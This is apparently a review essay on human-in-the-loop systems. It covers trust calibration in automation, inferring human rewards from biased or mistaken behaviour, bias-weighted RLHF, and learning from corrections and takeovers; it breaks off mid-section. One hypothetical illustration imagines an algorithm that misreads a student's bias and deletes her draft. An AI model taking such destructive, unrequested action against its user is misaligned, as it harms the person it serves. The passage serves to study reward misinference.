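# Learning from errors and calibrating trust when people and machines work together

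## Errors, trust and the person in the loop

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person teaches, advises, corrects or approves a machine while the machine learns or works. Examples include spam filters, autopilots, software that suggests diagnoses to doctors, and chatbots that learn from people's ratings. In all of these, both the person and the machine make mistakes. A person might mislabel a message or turn the wrong way, and a machine might block a legitimate payment or steer a ship off course. Research on these mistakes comes from fields that developed largely separately, including human factors (the engineering psychology of cockpits and control rooms) and machine learning. A newer literature on human-AI decision-making lies between the two.

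### Three roles

A teacher supplies the material a machine learns from, which may be labels (the right answer for each example), demonstrations (a performance of the task for the machine to imitate) or preferences (a choice between two outputs). Anyone who marks an email as junk is teaching a spam filter with a label. An advisee makes a decision with advice from the machine, like a driver whose navigation app suggests a detour. A supervisor watches a machine act and can step in. The same driver becomes a supervisor when she switches on lane-keeping, because the car now steers and she has to notice when it steers badly.

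The roles differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A driver who ignores the proposed detour stays on her old route, but if she ignores the lane-keeping, the car keeps steering. When a supervisor doesn't intervene, it is therefore hard to tell whether she approves or isn't paying attention.

Supervising may be the hardest of these jobs, for reasons Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation*. In the industrial process plants and flight decks she wrote about, designers who thought the operator unreliable automated whatever they could. The operator kept the tasks that the designer "cannot think how to automate", and had to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over is also hard,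 because manual skill fades without practice. An operator who has spent months monitoring may make the process oscillate when he takes the controls, and he has to take them when something has already gone wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual.

Bainbridge's sharpest point is that a company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. A person whose judgement was not good enough to make those decisions has no clear basis for accepting or refusing them, and she called this "an impossible task". She argued from other researchers' experiments and from cases she knew, and offered no measurements of her own. She also concluded that the systems that least often need a human may require the most spending on that human's training, which is still awkward for anyone who buys reliable automation.

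In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three problems in how people use automation. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the failure to use automation that could help. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Bainbridge made a similar complaint. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

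*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of too much trust in automation and too little. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of automation.

### What counts as an error

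An error is a departure from a standard. Sometimes the standard is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, as when a biopsy settles whether the shadow on a scan was a tumour. In other cases, such as the temperature of a living room, the only standard is what the person wants. She can still err, by pressing the wrong button or choosing something she will regret. But a machine that tries to serve her has no independent answer to check against, because it has to infer what she wants from the same behaviour that may contain the mistake.

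Many tasks mix the two, including some that look purely technical. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked 72 psychology students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an automated aid. The researchers computed the best manoeuvre by weighting safety, efficiency and the rules of the sea equally. They programmed the aid to recommend the opposite turn on 4 of the 32 trials that required one. On eight other trials the aid advised staying on course, which was always correct by the researchers' standard. When students ignored this advice, they passed the other ship at about twice the distance (69 pixels against 33). The scoring rule counted this as an error because it penalised needless changes of heading, but a captain who wanted to keep well clear of the other ship would have considered it good seamanship.

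Errors also differ in whether they are systematic or random. We can write a judgement as *x = s + b + e*, where *s* is the standard, *b* is systematic bias (a constant error in one direction) and *e* is a slip (random error that averages to zero). Averaging *n* independent judgements reduces the variance of the random error from σ² to σ²/*n* but doesn't change *b*. However, an observer who knows *b* can subtract it.

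The students at the simulated helm showed this kind of bias. They followed the aid's correct advice 82% of the time when it told them to turn right and 61% of the time when it told them to turn left. Their instructions had included a rule to pass behind the other ship, which generally means turning right. Their refusals of good advice were therefore partly predictable rather than purely random.

Machines that detect or warn can make two kinds of error, false alarms (a warning with no fault) and misses (a fault with no warning). A designer can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other, by moving the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but the share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 5% of the fault-free hours. Over 100,000 hours, it catches 99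 of the 100 faults and gives 4,995 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in fifty is real, even though most buyers would call the detector accurate. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and many of those false alarms to designers who had set the threshold without considering how rare the condition was.

The two errors also seem to weaken different habits. Dixon and Wickens based two experiments with simulated drones on this idea. False alarms make people less ready to act when the alarm sounds. Misses affect whether people get on with other work while the alarm is quiet or keep checking the raw data themselves. The reason for this difference is less clear. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, note that it could come from how noticeable each kind of error is, or from people's trust in the system.

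### When an error is informative

An error is informative when it changes what an observer should believe about the one who erred, the task or the goal. Probability theory can quantify the first kind of change. Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 70% of the time. A wrong answer is three times as probable at the lower rate (0.3 against 0.1), so after one mistake the odds are three to one that the system is right only 70% of the time. A right answer shifts the odds the other way by a factor of only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so it takes five right answers in a row to outweigh one mistake. A sharp loss of confidence after one failure can therefore be rational, depending on the user's prior beliefs and the accuracy rates being compared.

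The second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, with 56 students, shows how an aid's errors can give people information about the task. The researchers made the aid err more often where the two possible turns were hard to tell apart. Of its eight wrong recommendations, five fell on the twelve hardest problems, three on the eleven of medium difficulty and none on the nine easy ones. A running tally would show only that the aid's turn advice was right 75% of the time. People would also have to note which problems it got wrong to learn that its advice on the easy ones was safe to follow.

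An intervention can also reveal a person's goal. For example, a driver might take the wheel to give a cyclist more room, even though the car is well inside its lane. The lane-keeping has not malfunctioned, and her intervention shows how much distance she wants. A machine that treated this as a steering fault would learn the wrong lesson.

One event can often fit more than one of these interpretations. Bainbridge described an operator who takes manual control of a plant, sees it respond strangely and cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or he has misjudged his own action. Someone has to identify the cause of an error correctly before anyone can learn from it.

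People can learn from an error only if someone notices it, and automation can make errors harder to notice. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller may mask a developing failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". People who control a process by hand often see the effect of a mistake within seconds and correct it. When they set up automatic equipment, they can make the same kinds of mistake and carry on because they get no feedback. For many decisions made with machine advice, the correct answer becomes known months later or never. A bank that turns down a loan applicant, for example, does not find out whether she would have repaid. Researchers use the term "ground-truth feedback" for learning the correct answer after a decision. Its absence limits what both the person and the machine can learn.

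### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Everyday speech blurs trustworthiness, trust and reliance. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, how well it performs the task at hand. Trust is an attitude of the person. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review, reports that philosophers and psychologists agree on this, and also that both trust and trustworthiness depend on context, so someone may trust a system with one job but not another. Reliance is behaviour, the act of accepting or following the machine's output. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

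Some philosophers would object to saying that people trust machines. They reserve "genuine trust" for those who can have goodwill and moral obligations, and speak of "mere reliance" when a person acts on the probability that a device will work (*Healthy Distrust in AI systems*, 2025). Most experimental work uses "trust" to mean only a belief or attitude about how well the machine will perform, leaving goodwill aside.

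A person's trust in a machine, their reliance on it and the machine's accuracy can vary independently. A pharmacist might distrust the software that screens prescriptions for dangerous combinations because it missed two last month. Ten minutes before closing, with a queue at the counter, she might still accept its all-clear without looking anything up. She is then relying on the software completely despite her low trust, and neither her trust nor her reliance changes how accurate it is.

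Experiments have found that people rely more on automated aids under time pressure. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which helped them when it was highly reliable and hurt them when it was not. One would expect this result if hurrying made them check less themselves rather than judge the aid better. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a smaller shift in a pathology experiment, in which participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. On a scale from 0 (complete discord with the program) to 1 (total alignment), their average rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, while their confidence in their own estimates barely changed.

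Workload can also affect whether people use automation. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 US Army aviators four simulated flight tasks at once and let them hand any of these to automation. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. They were more likely to follow an on-screen prompt to switch it on when they rated their workload higher. Setting the automation to 70% or 90% reliability made no detectable difference, though trials of about five minutes may have given the aviators little chance to notice.

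Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use, and the broader evidence does show a weak one. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. In the first ship experiment, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in what the students did, which is too little for a trust questionnaire to replace a record of behaviour.

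Haste is only one reason people's reliance on a source can differ from their trust in it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about where they turn for help with coursework. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, explaining, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Others trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them because they were embarrassed or didn't want to be a bother. The interviews show both reliance without trust and trust without reliance, though eight are too few to show how common either is. Lee and See describe a more mundane form of trust without reliance, in which operators trust the automation and mean to use it but lack the time to engage it.

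Reliance can be high or low for many reasons, so how much people rely on a machine is weak evidence of whether they rely on it well. A person who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without ever having told good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore count two kinds of error, over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Accepting incorrect advice should count as over-reliance only if the person could have done better. Someone who follows a wrong forecast when no better one was available has merely been unlucky. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the cases at hand, not only on average.

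Research on teachers, advisees and supervisors addresses the same two questions. The first is what people and machines can learn from each other's errors when some errors go unnoticed and others have several possible explanations. The second is when a person's trust in the machine follows the evidence about it.

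## What a person's mistakes reveal about what they want

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what she does, chooses or corrects, including her mistakes. The reward is a number that represents how much she values an outcome. A machine that only copies her behaviour fails when circumstances change. For example, a robot can't reuse its owner's memorised route for carrying a mug across her kitchen in a different kitchen, but it can plan a new route if it has worked out that she wants coffee kept away from laptops.

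People make mistakes, so a machine needs an assumption about how they make them before it can infer anything from their behaviour. Whether those mistakes mislead the machine or help it depends on that assumption.

### The Boltzmann model

Researchers most often assume that people are "Boltzmann-rational", as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) notes. When a person chooses between A and B, the probability that she picks A is

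P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at x = 0. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the better option more and more consistently. For any given β she errs more often when the two rewards are close, much as people confuse two similar wines more often than they confuse wine and vinegar.

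*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the usual derivation of the formula. Each time the person chooses, a random disturbance shifts the value of each option, and she picks the option with the higher total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula. In this derivation, all errors are random and none come from systematic bias.

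Suppose one person always picks tea over coffee. We can tell from her choices that she prefers tea, but not how strongly, because a slight preference and an overwhelming one would look the same. A second person picks tea 73% of the time. Since logistic(1) is about 0.73, β times the gap between her two rewards is about 1. We can estimate the size of the gap only because she picks coffee, the drink she values less, the other 27% of the time.

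Her choices determine only the product of β and the gap in value between the drinks, so a large gap with a low β fits as well as a small gap with a high β. A third drink lets us compare gaps. If she picks coffee over water 88% of the time, the product for that pair is about 2, and the gap between coffee and water is twice the gap between tea and coffee, whatever β is. The model then predicts that she will pick tea over water about 95% of the time, which can be tested. The estimates need a fair amount of data. If she picked tea over coffee 73 times out of 100, the 95% interval for that pair's product would run from about 0.6 to 1.5.

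### Why an irrational person can reveal more

The tea drinker who never errs tells an observer less than the one who does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, extended this idea from random slips to systematic biases. Their argument has four premises:

1. An observer can learn what a person wants from her behaviour only if she would have behaved differently had she wanted something else.
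2. Rational behaviour is often the same for many different rewards, because one plan can be the best for all of them.
3. Some biases make behaviour vary more with the reward.
4. The observer knows which bias the person has, and so can work backwards from the behaviour to the reward.

If all four hold, the observer can learn more from the biased person than from a rational one.

Mutual information makes the first premise precise. It is the observer's uncertainty about the reward before seeing the behaviour, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If four rewards are equally likely, the observer starts with two bits of uncertainty, which two yes-or-no questions could resolve. The behaviour provides both bits if it is different for each reward, and none if it is the same for all four.

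The second and third premises depend on the situation, and Chan and colleagues illustrate them with a driver who wants to merge into a lane where two slower cars are travelling. They gave her four possible rewards, which differed in how much she cared about keeping her speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars in every case, so her manoeuvre revealed less than a hundredth of a bit about her reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged if speed mattered little to her, but went off the road to overtake the car in front if it mattered enough. Her manoeuvre revealed about one bit, half of what an observer needed to identify her reward.

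Chan and colleagues also proved that the difference can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one option is worth nothing and the other is worth an unknown positive amount. A rational person always takes the second option and reveals nothing about the amount. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a probability that rises with the amount, so each amount gives a different probability. The proof makes the strong assumption that the observer knows these probabilities exactly. With β = 1, amounts of 5 and 6 give probabilities of 99.3% and 99.8%, and telling them apart reliably would take well over a thousand choices.

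To see how common the effect is, the researchers generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. There were 64 candidate rewards. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including optimism, an illusion of control over chance events, random noise and several forms of short-sightedness, and varied the strength of each. An observer that knew the exact bias watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its score was the probability it then gave to the true reward.

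With 30 steps, every bias but one led to better inference than rational behaviour at one or more strengths. The exception was from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice in which losses weigh more than equal gains. Strong optimism did best. But these comparisons used each bias at its most favourable strength, and many other strengths made inference worse, particularly the extreme ones. The experiment is good evidence that biases can help an informed observer, but only weak evidence that a particular person's biases would.

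All of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that experimenters can't assign a bias to a real person and have no independent record of her preferences to check the inference against.

The simulations also showed that when the observer treated a biased person as merely noisy, by applying the Boltzmann model, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour altogether. An observer that starts with 64 equally likely candidates and learns nothing still gives the true reward a probability of 1 in 64, whereas one that becomes confident in a wrong answer gives it less. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond her planning horizon. An observer using the Boltzmann model assumes she saw both, and so infers that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one.

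### Can behaviour reveal the bias?

Chan and colleagues' conclusion depends on knowing how the person errs, but the same behaviour can fit different combinations of errors and goals. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, but a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later could have behaved in the same way. An algorithm that attributed her behaviour to a weakness for immediate pleasures might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy them again.

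Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of her biases. Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces exactly her behaviour, since the planner can ignore the reward and always output what she in fact does. Even an observer who knew what she would do in every situation therefore couldn't identify her reward from her behaviour alone, and more data wouldn't help.

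Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation that fits, but here that preference favours absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Some absurd explanations come close to this minimum, such as that the person wants nothing and simply acts as she does, or that she wants precisely each thing she does and never errs. A sensible explanation needs more information, such as how much an irrelevant number sways her bids for wine and how much it sways her bids for chocolate.

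The weakest step is the claim that sensible explanations are longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments and call a conjecture. Another of their results doesn't depend on it. If the reward in any explanation is reversed, and the planner is also reversed so that it seeks what it used to avoid, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. Someone who opens an umbrella in the rain may want to stay dry and be planning well, or may want to get wet and be planning as badly as possible. The second description is longer only by the two reversals, so simplicity can hardly separate a person's reward from its exact opposite. One could design an odd programming language in which the sensible description happened to be short, but the problem remains in any language that expresses a reversal briefly.

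A narrower impossibility result holds without assuming such perverse planners. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who learn by trial and error which of several options pays off, but who misperceive some of the results. For example, a diner might fail to notice one good meal in five. If a restaurant serves a good meal 75% of the time, she experiences it as good 60% of the time, and she behaves exactly like an attentive diner whose restaurant is good 60% of the time. The researchers proved that when such a misperception doesn't depend on the user's beliefs, an observer who sees only her choices can do no better than guess whether she has it.

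A person with confirmation bias, by contrast, overlooks bad results mainly from options she already believes in. Biechy and colleagues showed that an observer could expose this bias by making a favoured option fail repeatedly, since a biased user keeps choosing the option after an unbiased one would give up on it. In their simulations, 16 forced failures separated the two types well, though they add that this many failures in a row would drive real users away and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to such a test, because it already assumes the observer knows how the person would respond to any test. The test works because the researchers assumed in advance that the user was one of two types.

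### How much an approximate model helps

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that reward inference needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them. The practical question is how strong the assumptions have to be.

Shah and colleagues tried to infer a demonstrator's rewards using few assumptions. They trained a neural network to imitate how the demonstrator plans, then searched for the rewards that would lead the network to produce the observed behaviour. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that they knew the rewards for some tasks or that the demonstrator was close to rational. They built in the assumption of near-rationality by first training the network on rational behaviour. The demonstrators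 were simulated agents moving around a grid, some rational and some biased, with and without random noise. The table gives the share of the maximum possible reward that a machine would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over all demonstrators.

| Model of the demonstrator's planning | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
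| Learned, with rewards known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from near-rational planning | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither aid | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The rows above it show that a modest assumption can restore most of the lost reward.

Shah and colleagues were nonetheless lukewarm about learning biases from data, because their neural network planned only approximately. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, an exact planner obtained 98.1% of the possible reward and the learned one 86.9%, and they judged that this loss far outweighed the benefit. Their full results look more mixed. The exact planner did better for all six demonstrators without noise, but it did badly with most of the noisy ones and averaged only 71.9%. Better neural planners would strengthen the case for learning biases. The assumption that people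 plan the same way across tasks is harder to defend, since someone may be patient with money and impatient in traffic.

A model of human error may not need to be very accurate. In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer who knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength often did much better than one who used the Boltzmann model. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

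*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions are continuous, a model of a person can be arbitrarily close to their true behaviour and still, in the worst case, lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. But the proof makes the person and the model differ at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, which real biases are unlikely to do. The paper also shows that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model if, roughly, raising the reward for an option never makes a person less likely to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. This condition is plausible but not universal, and the paper includes a simple navigation problem where it fails.

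Hong and colleagues also used data from ten volunteers who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The researchers had placed the pad, so they knew the players' goal. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed competent play would infer the wrong position for the pad. The researchers built a model that imitated the players' pooled behaviour and moved the observer's model towards it in steps. The error in the inferred position shrank as the observer's model improved, and no small modelling error produced a disastrous inference. The test was narrow, with only ten people and one game, but it used mistakes that people made naturally.

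Later work deals with particular kinds of error. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) studies people who overreact to rare dangers. A learner that assumes they weigh probabilities correctly will mistake their attitude to risk for a difference in what they value. Modelling that attitude with a version of prospect theory gave a better reward function, but the method has not yet been tested on human subjects. This bias did no better than rationality in the experiment by Chan and colleagues, but it may still be worth modelling when people have it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning the task, and whose errors therefore change over time. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

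### Giving suspect choices less weight

Chatbot developers use the Boltzmann model on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to score well on it. If people's choices are biased, the chatbot can learn those biases. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that give each person a separate β, but notes that many of them assume a person is equally reliable in every context.

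Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave each comparison its own β. A language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and the formula

β = logistic(k(τ − D))

turns this estimate into a weight. The threshold τ sets the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. On their larger dataset the researchers used τ = 0.4 and k = 30. A choice with D = 0.2 then keeps a β of almost 1, while one with D = 0.5 gets about 0.05.

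β has to vary between comparisons for a minority of correct labels to outweigh a biased majority. Suppose that of four labels on a question, three favour the biased answer and one favours the correct answer. If all four share the same β, the best fit always gives the biased answer the higher reward, and changing β only changes the size of the gap. If the biased labels have a β less than a third of the correct label's, the best fit gives the correct answer the higher reward.

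Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. The smaller set has 205 questions on eight biases, and the larger has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. A well-known question of this kind describes Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. The researchers paired the correct answer to each question with a biased one, and in the main experiment they marked the biased answer as preferred in three out of four labels.

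On the larger set, a small language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training, about 1.7% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the variable β. On the smaller set, it scored 9–10% with a fixed β and 49.2% with the variable β. With only 21 test questions in the smaller set, the variable β's advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

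The method worked much better when the judge assessed the answer a person had chosen and not just the question. In a separate comparison on the smaller set, setting β only by how likely the question was to trigger a bias gave 9.4% correct answers, while setting it by the chosen answer gave 54.6%. A correct answer to the Linda question is an especially useful label, and a method that discounts every answer to a tricky question wastes it.

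How much the method helps depends on how well the judge recognises the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where the judge was close to guessing, accuracy was at most one point higher.

The main limitation is that the researchers constructed the biased labels. Real annotators' mistakes would be less regular and probably harder to spot. Every question also had a correct answer, so it was clear which choice was the error, but many of the comparisons used to train chatbots have no correct answer. If someone prefers a blunt reply to a tactful one, a judge that attributes this to bias may be overruling her. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less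 rational.

### Discounting an error or learning from it

Lowering β makes a suspect choice count for less, but doesn't reverse the choice or draw any other information from it. If all the labels on a question were biased, the reward model would still favour the biased answer, only more weakly. Chan and colleagues' approach extracts more information from the same error. When the short-sighted driver leaves the road to overtake, an algorithm that discounts suspect behaviour would set aside the one manoeuvre that shows how much she cares about speed.

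Learning from an error takes more knowledge than discounting it. Suppose a graduate student's estimates of how long a task will take are usually half the true time. An assistant can discount her estimate of two weeks if it only suspects the estimate is unreliable, but to correct it to four weeks, the assistant must know the direction and size of her bias. If it gets these wrong, its correction may be further from the truth than her estimate. Discounting seems safer when a bias is easy to detect but hard to measure, provided that other evidence is available.

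A person's mistakes can also show a machine what to ask about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee and keeps the cup away from her laptop but pays little attention to how close it passes to people. Her demonstrations are poor evidence of what she wants near people, and taken at face value they suggest she doesn't mind how close the cup gets. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about people, and asks her to choose between pairs of movements that differ in their distance from people. It can also tell her which aspect it is unsure about. In simulations, discarding the misleading evidence improved the results by 13% on average after five questions.

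The researchers then tried the method with 12 volunteers. The discarding and the explanation each improved the reward that the robot inferred, and they worked better together. The researchers told the robot which aspect the earlier teaching had neglected, so the study did not test whether the robot could have found this out from a real teacher's demonstrations. Directing the teacher's attention also had a drawback. In simulations with one neglected aspect, the benefit of the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about people alone do not show how to balance people against laptops. One volunteer was similarly unsure how much weight to give the named aspect over the others.

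## How machines learn from being corrected

When a machine makes a mistake and a person objects, the objection is evidence about a particular output or movement. How much the machine can learn from it depends on the form the objection takes.

An editor who underlines a word in a machine translation shows where an error is but not how to fix it. If she types in the right word, she shows both. Someone who takes over from a moving robot shows when it was doing badly enough for her to step in, and then shows what she would do instead. A person's brain may also react to a mistake, whether or not she acts on it. Sensors can detect this reaction with almost no effort from her, but the signal is noisy and doesn't show what the machine should have done.

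### Marking an error or supplying the answer

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared marking the errors in machine translations with correcting them. Ten people, most of them translation students, worked on TED talks that a machine had translated from English into German. Each participant marked the wrong words in 100 sentences and rewrote another 100 where they saw a need. Rewriting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it.

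The researchers then trained the translation system further on about 1,000 sentences of each kind. Training on corrections made the rewritten sentence more probable. Training on marks used the machine's own sentence, making each unmarked word more probable and each marked word less probable. The table shows how many edits per 100 words are needed to turn the system's output into an independent human translation, so lower is better.

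| Further training | Edits per 100 words |
|---|---|
| None | 58.6 |
| All corrections | 57.4 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 |
| All marks | 57.4 |
| Marks placed at random | 58.1 |

Making a fifth of the corrections took about as much effort as making all the marks, and for the same effort the marks helped more. Both produced small gains, and even random marks produced part of the improvement. Three bilingual raters slightly favored corrections. When the system was trained on corrections, they preferred the new translation in 49% of cases and the original in 35%. When it was trained on marks, the figures were 43% and 36%.

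When annotators marked errors, they left about a quarter of the sentences alone, but when they rewrote sentences, they left only three of about 1,000 unchanged. Some of their edits changed translations that were already accurate and fluent, and a system that learns from such edits has no way to separate fixed errors from changes of taste. Marking had less of this problem, but annotators agreed less about how much of a sentence was wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections.

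Fixing an output also doesn't always teach the machine anything lasting. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, reviews software that outlines objects in images, such as cells or tumours. Some tools use a person's click only to redraw the current outline, while others retrain a model that will process later images. Even with retraining, correcting outputs may improve a model no more than ordinary labelling does in the same time. In one experiment Sporring discusses, two people spent equal time either correcting a model's output or labelling images in full, and the resulting models did not differ significantly.

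### Why a learner that copies goes astray

A robot or a self-driving car has to continue from wherever its last action left it, so a mistake can make its next action harder, whereas a bad translation of one sentence doesn't make the next sentence harder to translate.

The simplest way to train such a machine is behavioural cloning, in which it learns from recordings of an expert to predict what the expert would do in each situation. An expert driver stays in the middle of the lane, so nearly all the recordings show the car there. The learner copies her well in those situations, but sooner or later it steers slightly wrong. The car is then closer to the edge than in any recording. The learner has no examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes the car still further from anything in the data.

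Suppose the learner errs at a rate ε of one step in 1,000 in familiar situations and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first error. The probability that it has made an error by step *t* is about ε*t*. Adding this up over a task of *T* steps gives about ε*T*²/2 wrong steps. That is about 5 in a task of 100 steps and 19 in a task of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors. If errors didn't compound, the learner would average 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps.

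Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner, and repeat from step 2.

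*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that at step 3 the expert in effect says whether she agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done. The data now include a car near the edge of the lane, along with the expert's instruction to steer back. After enough rounds, ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it actually reaches, so it makes about ε*T* errors in a task of *T* steps. The errors grow linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically.

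This guarantee depends on mistakes being recoverable. The bound includes a factor for how much one wrong action worsens the outcome even if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and that factor is large if the action sends the car over a cliff. Retraining on all the data is optional. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that the guarantee holds for any "no-regret" update method, meaning one whose average performance over the rounds catches up with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

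Ross and his co-authors tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. DAgger did better than earlier methods on both. The procedure is more awkward with a physical robot, because the expert has to watch the robot make mistakes and say what she would have done, without being able to control it. A variant called HG-DAgger lets her take over when she sees fit, and trains the robot on what she then does.

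### What people do when they take over

Algorithms that learn from takeovers usually make one of two assumptions. HG-DAgger assumes the person's actions are close to the best available, so it copies them. RLIF assumes people step in at the moment of error, so it penalises whatever the robot did just before the takeover. Researchers often build the same assumptions into the simulated people they use to test algorithms, sometimes with the Boltzmann model.

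*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked both assumptions against real behaviour. Eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely supervised a simulated arm over 24 training runs as it learned three manipulation tasks. To judge the participants' decisions, the researchers trained a reference controller for each task, along with a value function that estimated how close the robot was to success.

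People took over in response to a stall rather than a single bad move. When they stepped in, the robot's current action was about as good as at other times, but its recent progress was worse, with the value levelling off or falling over the preceding steps.

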